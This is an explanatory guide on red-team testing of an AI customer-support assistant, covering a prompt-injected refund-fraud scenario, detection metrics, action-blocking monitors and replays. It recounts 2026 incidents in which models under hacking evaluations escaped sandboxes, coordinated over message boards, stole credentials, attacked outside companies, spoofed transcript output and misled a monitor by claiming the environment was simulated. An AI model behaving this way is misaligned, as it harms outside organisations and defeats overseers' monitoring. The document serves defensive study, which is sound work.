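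The control team also needs a harmless test event to prove that alerts reach the security desk. A Microsoft workshop uses a simulated jailbreak attempt, phishing link and suspicious client program to trigger three types of alert, which participants then investigate. This kind of check can expose a gap in alerting that a test of the guardrail alone would miss. On the Microsoft Learn forum, one user reported that the filter blocked known jailbreak prompts but no alerts had appeared after several days of testing. This is a single report, and the user may have misconfigured the settings, but the same fault would make an attentive security desk look negligent.

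The readiness check traces one refund to the analyst's screen, but somebody could change a setting afterwards. The team should repeat the check on the day of the exercise with an event that doesn't resemble a planned attack. If the desk gets a test alert every morning all year round, the repeat check won't make analysts more alert than usual.

### One run, minute by minute

In this invented run, the attacker sends the kettle email from one account. The copy uses the settings planned for production, and the analyst doesn't know about the exercise.

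| Time | What happens | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The email arrives. The scanner gives it 0.72 and lets it through, because the blocking threshold is 0.8 | Mail server log and guardrail record |
| 10:02 | The assistant requests a $190 refund, the refund guardrail approves it, and the dummy company pays | Tool span and payment log |
| 10:03 | A rule finds that the warehouse has no record of the returned kettle and raises an alert | Alert log |
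| 10:11 | An analyst opens the alert | Security desk's queue |
| 10:19 | The analyst declares an attack and phones the engineer | Observer's notes and phone record |
| 10:24 | The engineer disables the copy's refund tool | Configuration log |

Prevention had failed by 10:02. The email scored just below the scanner's threshold. The refund guardrail confirmed that the order existed and that the amount matched the price, but relied on the assistant's statement that the customer had returned the kettle. The payment software enforced only the $200 limit. None of these checks used the warehouse's records.

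The alert rule detected the attack because it checked there, but it reads the payment log, so it could act only after the refund had been paid. The retailer had the information it needed at 10:02, and running the same check before payment would have stopped the refund. This would delay refunds for honest customers whose parcels are still in the post. The retailer could also lower the scanner's threshold to 0.7, but this would block genuine complaints that score between 0.7 and 0.8, and the attacker could still reword the email.

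The refund tool stayed on for 22 minutes after the payment. The alert rule took one minute to fire, the alert waited eight minutes in the queue, the analyst investigated for eight, and the engineer took five to disable the tool. Suppose the observer noted that the analyst spent five minutes of the investigation looking for the email behind the refund, because the alert gave an order number but no conversation identifier. Adding the identifier to the alert would probably help more than urging the analyst to work faster. The logs alone would have shown when the analyst opened the alert and declared the attack, but not the search for the email.

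Whether 22 minutes is fast enough depends on the attacker's pace. With one email, the retailer loses $190 whatever the analyst does. If the attacker had obtained a refund every ten minutes, the retailer would have paid the third at 10:22 and lost $570 in total. At one a minute, it would have paid all twenty by 10:21, and disabling the tool at 10:24 would have stopped none of them.

The control team should also confirm that containment worked. It sends a scripted refund request after 10:24 and checks that the copy refuses it. It then looks for refunds already pending at the dummy company, since switching off the tool may not cancel them.

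### Monitors that block an action

A monitor that acts before a payment is made can prevent the loss that the 10:03 alert only reported. After its models reached real systems during evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier (a model that sorts activity into categories) to watch models under test. It looks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

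Anthropic's classifier protects outside systems from the model being tested. In a live-fire test, the monitor on the red team's AI agent serves the same purpose and should stay on during every run. A monitor that defends the product would instead check what the support assistant is about to do.

OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a product monitor of this kind, called auto-review. A second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. To adapt this, the retailer would have to make the monitor cover refunds explicitly, because the assistant can pay them with its ordinary permissions. An employee would also have to confirm risky calls in place of the user, who is the customer and may be the attacker.

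Automatic blocking makes it harder to test the staff. If a monitor had denied the refund at 10:02, the rule that checks paid refunds would not have fired at 10:03. The analyst would have received either nothing or a notice that the software had already dealt with an attack. That would be a good result for the retailer, but the test wouldn't show whether the analyst could recognise the fraud. The analyst's ability still matters because the attacker can keep rewording the email until a version gets past the monitor.

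The control team can test the staff behind the monitor separately from the product by running some attacks in record-only mode. In this mode, the monitor records what it would have blocked but lets the action proceed and doesn't notify the desk. Runs with blocking on test the product as customers will use it, and the retailer should report the two sets of results separately. Record-only mode suits the unannounced runs, whose purpose is to test people.

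The analyst's response to a block is also worth observing. One denied refund should prompt a search for similar emails from other accounts, and an analyst who marks the notice as "handled" and closes it may miss nineteen others. Human review can fail even when the monitor is right. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

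If a monitor ends the task, the run ends too, and the later defences go untested. For example, the monitor might stop a six-message attempt to obtain customer data at the second message. The control team can then start another run from the third message, with the monitor in record-only mode, and note that the attacker reached that point only with the team's help.

### How often defenders notice

Published observations of blue-team detection come mostly from ordinary networks, not AI products. One of the most detailed is CISA's 2022 assessment of a large US critical-infrastructure organisation, which had requested it. The red team tried to stay hidden for the first part of the three-month exercise, then deliberately took 13 actions that should have provoked a response.

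CISA recorded no reported reaction to ten of the thirteen events, including when the red team sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, locked several administrators out of their accounts and created a new account with control over the whole domain. In one of the other three events, defenders interrupted the red team's collection of network information, isolated the machine and sent it for forensic examination. In another, four employees reported simulated ransomware on their screens. In the third, antivirus software removed a malicious file, which doesn't show that any security staff noticed.

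The organisation had strong prevention at its perimeter and weak detection behind it, the reverse of the kettle run. The red team found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses, and it could not crack any of the passwords it collected from 610 service accounts. But "None" in CISA's table could mean that an event left no log, that it raised no alert, or that an analyst saw it and dismissed it. A live-fire test needs to record which of these happened, because each needs a different fix.

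Two other CISA assessments show failures at different stages of detection and response. CISA (2024) describes an unannounced test of a federal civilian agency that began in early 2023. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the red team stayed on the network for five months before telling the agency's monitoring centre and starting to work with it. The agency had collected, kept and analysed its logs poorly, and bureaucracy and decentralised teams also hindered its defenders. In CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, defenders at another organisation found evidence of the red team's first activity but failed to act promptly, and the red team went on to compromise the whole domain. It had got in through a hidden access program left by an earlier security assessment.

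These individual cases can't provide a typical detection rate, partly because organisations may ask for a test when they already suspect a problem. A controlled experiment is better for finding out what helps analysts. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) inserted two attacks into recorded traffic from a university's monitoring centre. They gave 124 students, working in 63 groups, 50 minutes to find them. Some groups had the standard set of 19,731 alert rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules that were irrelevant to the university, such as those for chat software.

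Of the groups with the standard rules, 57% reported at least one of the attacks, compared with 71% of those with fewer rules, a difference that could be due to chance. One attack raised several alerts, and the groups found it about equally often under both sets of rules. The other raised only one alert, and the odds of reporting it were about three times as high with the irrelevant rules switched off. The kettle email also raises only one alert, so a noisy queue is a particular danger for the retailer.

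The students were not experienced analysts, which probably lowered their success rate, but they knew that at least one attack was coming and faced no penalty for false reports. Only 48 of their 162 reports concerned the inserted attacks. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how professional analysts would perform. The comparison between the two sets of rules is more reliable, because Rosso and colleagues assigned the groups at random.

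The result can also depend on who designs the attacks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) tested an automated detector on an industrial control system, but did not test staff. The detector caught 33 of the 37 attacks that the researchers launched themselves, or 89%. At two events where independent teams attacked the same system, it caught 10 of 18 and 21 of 31, or 63% overall. The paper attributes the gap to the different methods of attack. The developers who write the retailer's alert rules should therefore not be the only people who choose the attacks, since they are likely to think of the same tricks in both jobs.

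Organisers can also weaken an exercise by protecting it from disruption. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that US military exercises seldom let participants face realistic cyberattacks because these might interfere with other training goals. It warned that this gives troops and leaders false confidence and leaves them slow to detect real attacks. In the pre-production copy, the control team can let the fraud continue until the analyst stops it or the attacker runs out of accounts.

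## Scoring detection and retesting the fixes

Each fraud that runs to its end produces a record of when each stage of the defence happened and which stages never did. The control team uses these records to calculate how often and how fast the desk stops an attack, and the engineers use them to learn what to fix first.

### Times and rates

The control team needs four times from each run: when the first attack message arrived (t₀), when an alert appeared (t₁), when an analyst judged the activity to be an attack (t₂) and when containment took effect (t₃). It then calculates:

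- time to alert = t₁ − t₀
- time to triage = t₂ − t₁
- time to containment = t₃ − t₀

In the kettle run, these were 3, 16 and 24 minutes. Starting the containment clock at the alert would give 21 minutes and hide a slow alert rule.

An attack that nobody stops has no time to containment, so an average over only the contained runs makes a desk that catches only the easy attacks look better than it is. The median over all runs is a better measure, with every uncontained run counted as longer than any contained one. CISA's long covert tests instead measure dwell time, or how long an intruder stays on the network, which can be measured even when nobody notices the intrusion. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alerts for online services, adds reset time, which is how long an alert keeps firing after staff have solved the problem. If the refund alert fires for another hour after the engineer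 disables the tool, it could hide a second attack.

Three rates describe the alerts themselves. A session here is one customer's exchange with the assistant.

- recall = attacks that raise an alert ÷ all attacks
- precision = alerts caused by attacks ÷ all alerts
- false-alarm rate = honest sessions that raise an alert ÷ all honest sessions

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) scores monitors that block actions by their miss rate (the share of out-of-scope actions that the monitor approves) and false-block rate (the share of authorised actions that it blocks). The paper labels each action independently of the monitor's decision. The control team should likewise use the red team's log to decide what counts as an attack. An alert is a detection only if it concerns the account or refund involved in the attack. Otherwise a late-parcel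 alert that happened to fire at 10:03 would count as a success.

### The 100-run score

Under the retailer's original plan, analysts respond in only 24 of the 100 runs. If they contained 10 of those, the true containment rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 61%. Suppose the retailer therefore holds a second exercise of 100 runs, in which every attack gets past the guardrails and the desk has to handle it. The red team runs 20 different attacks five times each.

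| Stage | Runs that reach it | Share of previous stage | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack carried out | 100 | – | – |
| Logged | 92 | 92% | 8 |
| Alert raised | 70 | 76% | 22 |
| Recognised as an attack | 56 | 80% | 14 |
| Contained within the agreed limit | 42 | 75% | 14 |

The desk stops only about 42% of attacks, even though recall is 70% and every stage passes on at least three quarters of the attacks it receives. This is because the stages' rates multiply: 0.92 × 0.76 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42.

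Another 100 runs would probably give a somewhat different total. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 42 successes in 100 runs, the interval is about 33% to 52%. The formula also works when the count is zero, where the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), which tests security layers for AI agents, found no false positives in 10,000 samples and uses the formula to put an upper limit of 0.0384% on the false-positive rate.

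However, this interval is too narrow, because repeats of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction calculates an effective number of runs:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats of each attack, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five repeats and ρ = 0.5, the 100 runs are equivalent to about 33 independent runs, and the interval widens to about 27% to 59%. If the outcomes are identical, the 100 runs are equivalent to only 20, and the interval is 23% to 63%.

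Another method needs no guess about ρ. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), an evaluation of guardrails on 40 test scenarios, randomly resamples the scenarios 10,000 times, keeping each scenario's results together, and records how much the score varies. The paper cautions that the ranges describe its own scenarios and are not failure rates for the wider population. The retailer's 42% has the same limit, since real fraudsters will not use only those 20 attacks.

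The stage rates help the retailer decide what to improve. If better rules raised the alert rate among logged runs from 76% to 90%, about 83 attacks would raise an alert. With the later stages unchanged, analysts would recognise about 66 of them and contain about 50 in time. Perfect alert rules would raise that total only to 55. The retailer could also reach about 50 by containing 90% of recognised attacks on time instead of 75%, which might only take a second engineer on call.

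The later stages may change. The extra alerts come from attacks that the old rules missed, and people may find those attacks harder to recognise too. Looser rules also produce more false alarms, which lengthen the queue for every alert.

### Why the defence missed an attack

The control team uses the red team's log, the telemetry and the observer's notes to assign each of the 58 failures to the first stage that failed.

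| Type of miss | Runs | What the records show | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 8 | The red team acted, but the telemetry has no trace of it | Record the missing event, such as an edit to the document store |
| Log without alert | 22 | The event is there, but no rule fired | Write or correct a rule and try it on old logs |
| Alert unread | 6 | Nobody opened the alert in time | Cut false alarms, raise the alert's priority or add staff |
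| Alert dismissed | 8 | An analyst opened the alert and closed it as harmless | Put the evidence in the alert and set a written standard for closing it |
| Response too slow | 14 | The analyst was right, but containment came late | Give the analyst authority to act and a tested off switch |

Fixing one stage of detection may only reveal a failure at the next. Even once the logs include edits to the document store, detecting those eight attacks will still require a suitable rule.

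In two tests that CISA ran at the same time, its red team used nearly identical methods against a water utility and a government services organisation, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The utility's security centre stopped the intrusion within minutes, while the other organisation's received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

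Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that staff at the government organisation reviewed alerts from real red-team activity, could not work out who owned the system or what it was for, and marked the activity a false positive. They were also getting thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe than the real alerts. The organisation had no written escalation procedures, and its separate security centres could not see each other's alerts. In the retailer's table, this case counts as a dismissed alert. A list of system owners might have prevented this mistake, whereas another sensor would have given staff even more alerts to review.

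The utility reacted quickly, but the red team continued the test from the assumption that an attacker was already inside, and it eventually took full control of both organisations' domains. The organisations also differ in more than how they handle alerts, so comparing them can't prove why their responses differed.

People seem more likely to dismiss alerts as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused permission requests from a coding assistant. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, with no decline. The testers were not working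 on their own projects and had little to lose, so they were probably less careful than a professional analyst would be. The decline is still a good reason to limit how many alerts one person handles in a shift.

Two companies' repairs illustrate the last rows of the table. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing automated flags on training environments, after reviewers wrongly dismissed some. OpenAI is building tools that let responders stop evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. It is also defining in advance which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause an activity. The retailer's equivalent is a refund switch that the analyst can use without phoning anyone.

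### Why precision changes after launch

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so the figure from an exercise does not carry over to production. If π is the share of sessions that are attacks, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose recall is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 0.5% in both environments. Only the mix of traffic differs.

| Per 10,000 sessions | Exercise: one session in 10 is an attack | Production: one in 10,000 |
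|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1 |
| Attacks that raise an alert | 700 | 0.7 on average |
| False alarms | 45 | 50 |
| Precision | 94% | 1.4% |

An analyst in the exercise can assume that almost any alert is real, but in production the same rules produce about 72 alerts for every attack they catch. If each false alarm takes eight minutes to investigate, as the alert did in the kettle run, the false alarms from 10,000 sessions will waste nearly seven hours. Analysts will start closing alerts faster, and the 80% recognition rate from the exercise will probably fall.

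For half of the production alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.007%, or about one honest session in 14,000. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 43,000 honest sessions without a false alarm to support a rate that low. It can collect that many in shadow mode. Nobody knows before launch what share of sessions will be attacks, so the retailer should report recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculate precision for several plausible shares.

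The test can also distort the false-alarm rate. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, the testing software sent about 250 samples a second. One monitor had a rule against more than 60 requests a minute, so it correctly flagged the test traffic as abnormal and recorded many false positives. The retailer could make the same mistake by sending a day's legitimate email through the copy in ten minutes.

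Engineers can usually trade recall for fewer false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off. A quick first filter flags 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second check reasons more carefully about the flagged calls, which reduces false positives to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The 0.4% figure is fairly reliable because it comes from 10,000 real tool calls, but the 17% comes from only 52 real cases. Nine misses out of 52 would have a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%.

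Auto mode's recall also varied with the choice of attacks, so a recall figure is of little use without a description of the test set. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, Anthropic's full system missed 5.7%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing of auto mode in which the miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside what the classifier checks.

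In an article on its automated code reviewer, OpenAI says it accepted slightly lower recall for better precision, because people bypass defences that are slow or noisy. That choice suits a tool that developers can ignore. It also makes sense for the retailer's small refunds, but less so for leaks of customer data.

### Replaying monitors on recorded incidents

In a replay test, engineers feed a monitor the record of a past attack and count what it would have flagged. Replays need few resources, and the retailer can run them on its saved attack runs whenever somebody changes an alert rule. The best-known examples use the 2026 incidents in which models attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Those replays did not include a blue team or a defended product.

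In September 2026, Anthropic published replays of its three main incidents.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
| Auto-mode classifier, which reviews each action | Would have blocked | Mostly missed | Would have blocked |
| New offline monitor, which reads the record afterwards, including the model's reasoning | Missed | Would have flagged | Would have flagged |

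The cyber classifiers' perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions openly described an offensive hacking exercise. They would have stopped a legitimate exercise just as quickly, which is why Anthropic leaves them off in such tests. When Anthropic scored the models' actions alone, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet. This is strong evidence that the classifiers recognise hacking, but no evidence that they can distinguish a permitted target from a real company.

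The auto-mode result depends partly on what happens after a block. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. Three denials in a row also trigger a request for the user's approval. A monitor can therefore miss many individual actions and still stop an attack, provided someone is there to answer the request.

The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning repeatedly included claims that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

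Access to a model's reasoning can help a monitor. In the internal model's incident, the offline monitor would probably have found nothing if the model had not noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover cases where the reasoning helps and cases where it misleads, but it would also produce more false alarms. The auto-mode classifier leaves out the agent's own messages and the tool results, so that neither can lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic found that including them made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The retailer's refund guardrail failed in the same way as the offline monitor, by relying on the assistant's claim that the customer had returned the kettle.

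In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review, the product monitor in its coding tool Codex, on a set of runs from the Hugging Face incident. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of auto-review on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run code or steal data. On a third test set it caught 96.1% of runs, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than catching every dangerous action. Auto-review also checks only actions that an agent requests to run outside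 the sandbox, about 7% of all actions in an illustrative sample from OpenAI's internal use. In red-team exercises, attackers misled it into approving some commands.

Hindsight affects all these replays. Anthropic built its newest blocking monitors after the incidents, specifically to catch sandbox escapes, and they reliably catch the incidents that prompted them. That result mainly confirms that the monitors do what they were built to do. The cyber classifiers and auto mode were not designed for this kind of failure, so their results are more informative. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its retrospective searches for similar behaviour.

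The choice of incidents creates another bias, because a company can only replay attacks that somebody eventually discovered. The published results also don't include the number of harmless runs the same settings would have interrupted. And paging the security team doesn't stop anything if staff let the evaluation continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

A fairer replay uses a monitor that engineers froze before they saw the attack. The retailer can keep last month's alert rules, mix the new attack runs with a week of shadow-mode email, hide the labels and count the flags in each group. This one test measures both recall and the false-alarm rate.

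### Retesting with variants the engineers haven't seen

The red team first repeats the original attack to confirm that the fix works, but even a narrow fix can pass this test. If the engineers make the email scanner reject white text, the kettle email fails, but the same instruction may succeed in one-point type, in an attached PDF or in Spanish. Moving the warehouse check ahead of the payment is a better fix because it doesn't depend on the wording, although an attacker could still post back an empty box.

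To find such gaps, the red team can write ten variants of each attack, give the engineers five and keep the other five secret. Someone who had no part in the fix should write them. Once the engineers have seen detailed results, they know the secret variants, so the next round needs new ones.

Anthropic documents an example in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions over two weeks to see which ones auto mode missed. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it with a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.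 Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

At a 12% miss rate, that 2% would cancel nearly a third of the fix's gain. Out of 1,000 attacks, the fix would catch 60 of the 120 missed earlier but miss about 18 of the 880 caught earlier. A retest made up only of past failures would not reveal these new misses, so the retailer should also include attacks that its defences already stop.

A retest also needs attacks strong enough to show a difference. In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and attackers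 who could adapt to the newer models might have done better. If all ten attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the upper limit on the success rate is nearer 4% (3/72) than 0.4% (3/720).

The retailer will have trouble confirming its improvement from the total. If new alert rules raise containment from 42 to 50 in a second set of 100 runs, the 8-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, before any allowance for repeats. The alert rate among logged runs is a more sensitive measure. A rise from 70 to 83 out of 92 is about 14 points, with a margin of about 11. Running the old and new rules on the same saved logs is better still, because this removes chance differences between the two sets of attacks and only the runs on which the rules disagree count.

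### Release criteria

The retailer should write its release criteria before the first attack, while nobody knows which ones will be inconvenient. For the support assistant, they might be:

- **Customer data:** the planted customer's details don't leave the assistant in any run.
- **Refund fraud:** the lower end of the 95% interval for timely containment is at least 80%. With 100 independent runs, the desk must contain 88.
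- **False alarms:** a normal day's alerts in shadow mode take up no more than two hours of analysts' time.
- **Retest:** every fix works on the secret variants, and no attack that the defences used to stop now succeeds.
- **Expiry:** the result lapses when the retailer changes the model, the tools or the alert rules, or when a much stronger attacking model becomes available.

A score of 42 fails the second criterion by a wide margin, but the retailer needn't cancel the launch. It could have an employee approve every refund over $20, which would make slow detection much less expensive, and let the assistant pay larger amounts without approval once a retest supports it.

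An alternative is to compare the new system with whatever people use today. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user who clicks through permission requests. Users approve 97% of those requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The retailer could likewise compare the assistant's fraud losses with those of its human support staff, who also fall for false claims. A fair comparison must allow for scale, because a trick that works on the assistant can work on every copy of it the same night but may not work on every employee.

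Someone also has to keep the criteria from being changed after the results arrive. If the desk contains 86 attacks and the release needs 88, a colleague is likely to suggest that two of the failures were caused by faults in the copy. The colleague may well be right, so the control team should agree in advance what counts as a faulty run, and someone who doesn't know the score should apply that rule to successes and failures alike.

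## When test attacks reached real systems in 2026

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked outsiders during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests included no defended product and no blue team practising against the attacks, so the retailer can't use the incidents to judge how well its guardrails would hold or how fast its security desk would react. The models also ran without some of the safeguards that released versions have.

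The lessons that apply to live-fire testing are about the attacker's surroundings. A live-fire test with an AI red team also needs isolation, a monitor that follows the attacker, and staff who can stop a run. The incidents are especially useful evidence about staff, because the people at OpenAI and AISI who received the alerts were doing their normal jobs and did not know what they would find.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

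OpenAI ran its ExploitGym hacking tasks in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents escaped through the internal package mirror they used to fetch software.

Signs of trouble appeared well before the first alert. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the mirror asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon joined in. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access around that time. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the board was.

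On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a check of which network services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the mirror as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

They were right that the activity came from an evaluation, but that didn't mean the agents had permission for it. The agents' task did not include scanning OpenAI's research network. During a hacking test, almost any alert can be explained away as part of the test. The retailer's log of attacks offers some protection, because each entry lists a target as well as a sender. A scan of the network around the copy would come from a known red-team machine but match no entry in the log.

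OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for doubtful alerts might not have changed the decision in June, because an engineer could have sincerely called the port sweep a false alarm on the grounds that a test had caused it. The rule works only if engineers are not allowed to close an alert for that reason.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the mirror and took it out of service. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that let agents run commands. They took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had given administrator control, and brought a rebuilt mirror online on 6 July. That day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the repair may have looked sound. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

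The repair kept agents off the public internet for only a few hours before they found another route through the same mirror. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the first of the runs it examined to about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's timeline shows agents back on the public internet at 00:06, about three hours later. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the same kind of agent on the same kind of task, without first letting an attacker search the rebuilt mirror for other flaws.

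On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential settings, including production credentials. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several of its computing clusters, and they then downloaded four private code repositories.

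OpenAI did not contain this attack. METR found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC and concerned new activity inside OpenAI's systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a host machine. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

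On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's mirror in its own investigation. Making the connection had taken 23 days from the port-sweep alert. The retailer's control team can shorten this delay by checking every outside report of an attack, including those about suppliers, against its own exercise log.

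These alert times rely on OpenAI's account because METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or safeguards. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

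METR and OpenAI disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the "flags", the pieces of data that prove a successful break-in. They held back because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the calculated flags would have been accepted.

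METR's explanation fits the messages better, but the investigators could not rule out that one of the two models involved in the attack had misled them. The transcripts were so long that they had delegated much of the reading to that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could also redact the published text, although METR writes that it disclosed any important redactions in the report.

The most worrying finding for a live-fire test is that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained output that did not come from the command shown. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI writes that no attempt of this kind affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is consistent with the finding if OpenAI means that the stored records were unaltered, but anyone reading that transcript would still see a false result. The cases METR found were small trials, and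 the agents' preparations for them remained visible. The control team should still check a red-team agent's transcript against records that the agent can't reach, such as the copy's payment log.

### Anthropic and its partner Irregular

Anthropic's tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the environments, left them online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Irregular's statement both describe the open connection, but neither explains what each company had assumed about it. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models that there was no connection and set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

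Four models attacked real systems:

- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6**, in January, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.
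- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

No alert stopped any of these runs, although each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic concluded that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular explains that such monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of legitimate attacks, which most classifiers also flag. The models strayed in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations.

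The retailer has an easier job. An attack on its assistant should involve the copy's mailbox and little else, so its monitor can flag a connection to any other system without judging whether the activity looks hostile. Someone can also read the transcripts of 100 runs, or at least the end of each.

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July because OpenAI had published incidents of its own, and it halted all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, about three months earlier. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

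The January incident took even longer to find, because the first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no further cases as serious. A search of past records can create false confidence unless someone tests the search, as the retailer does with its planted markers.

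#### The judgement revised in September

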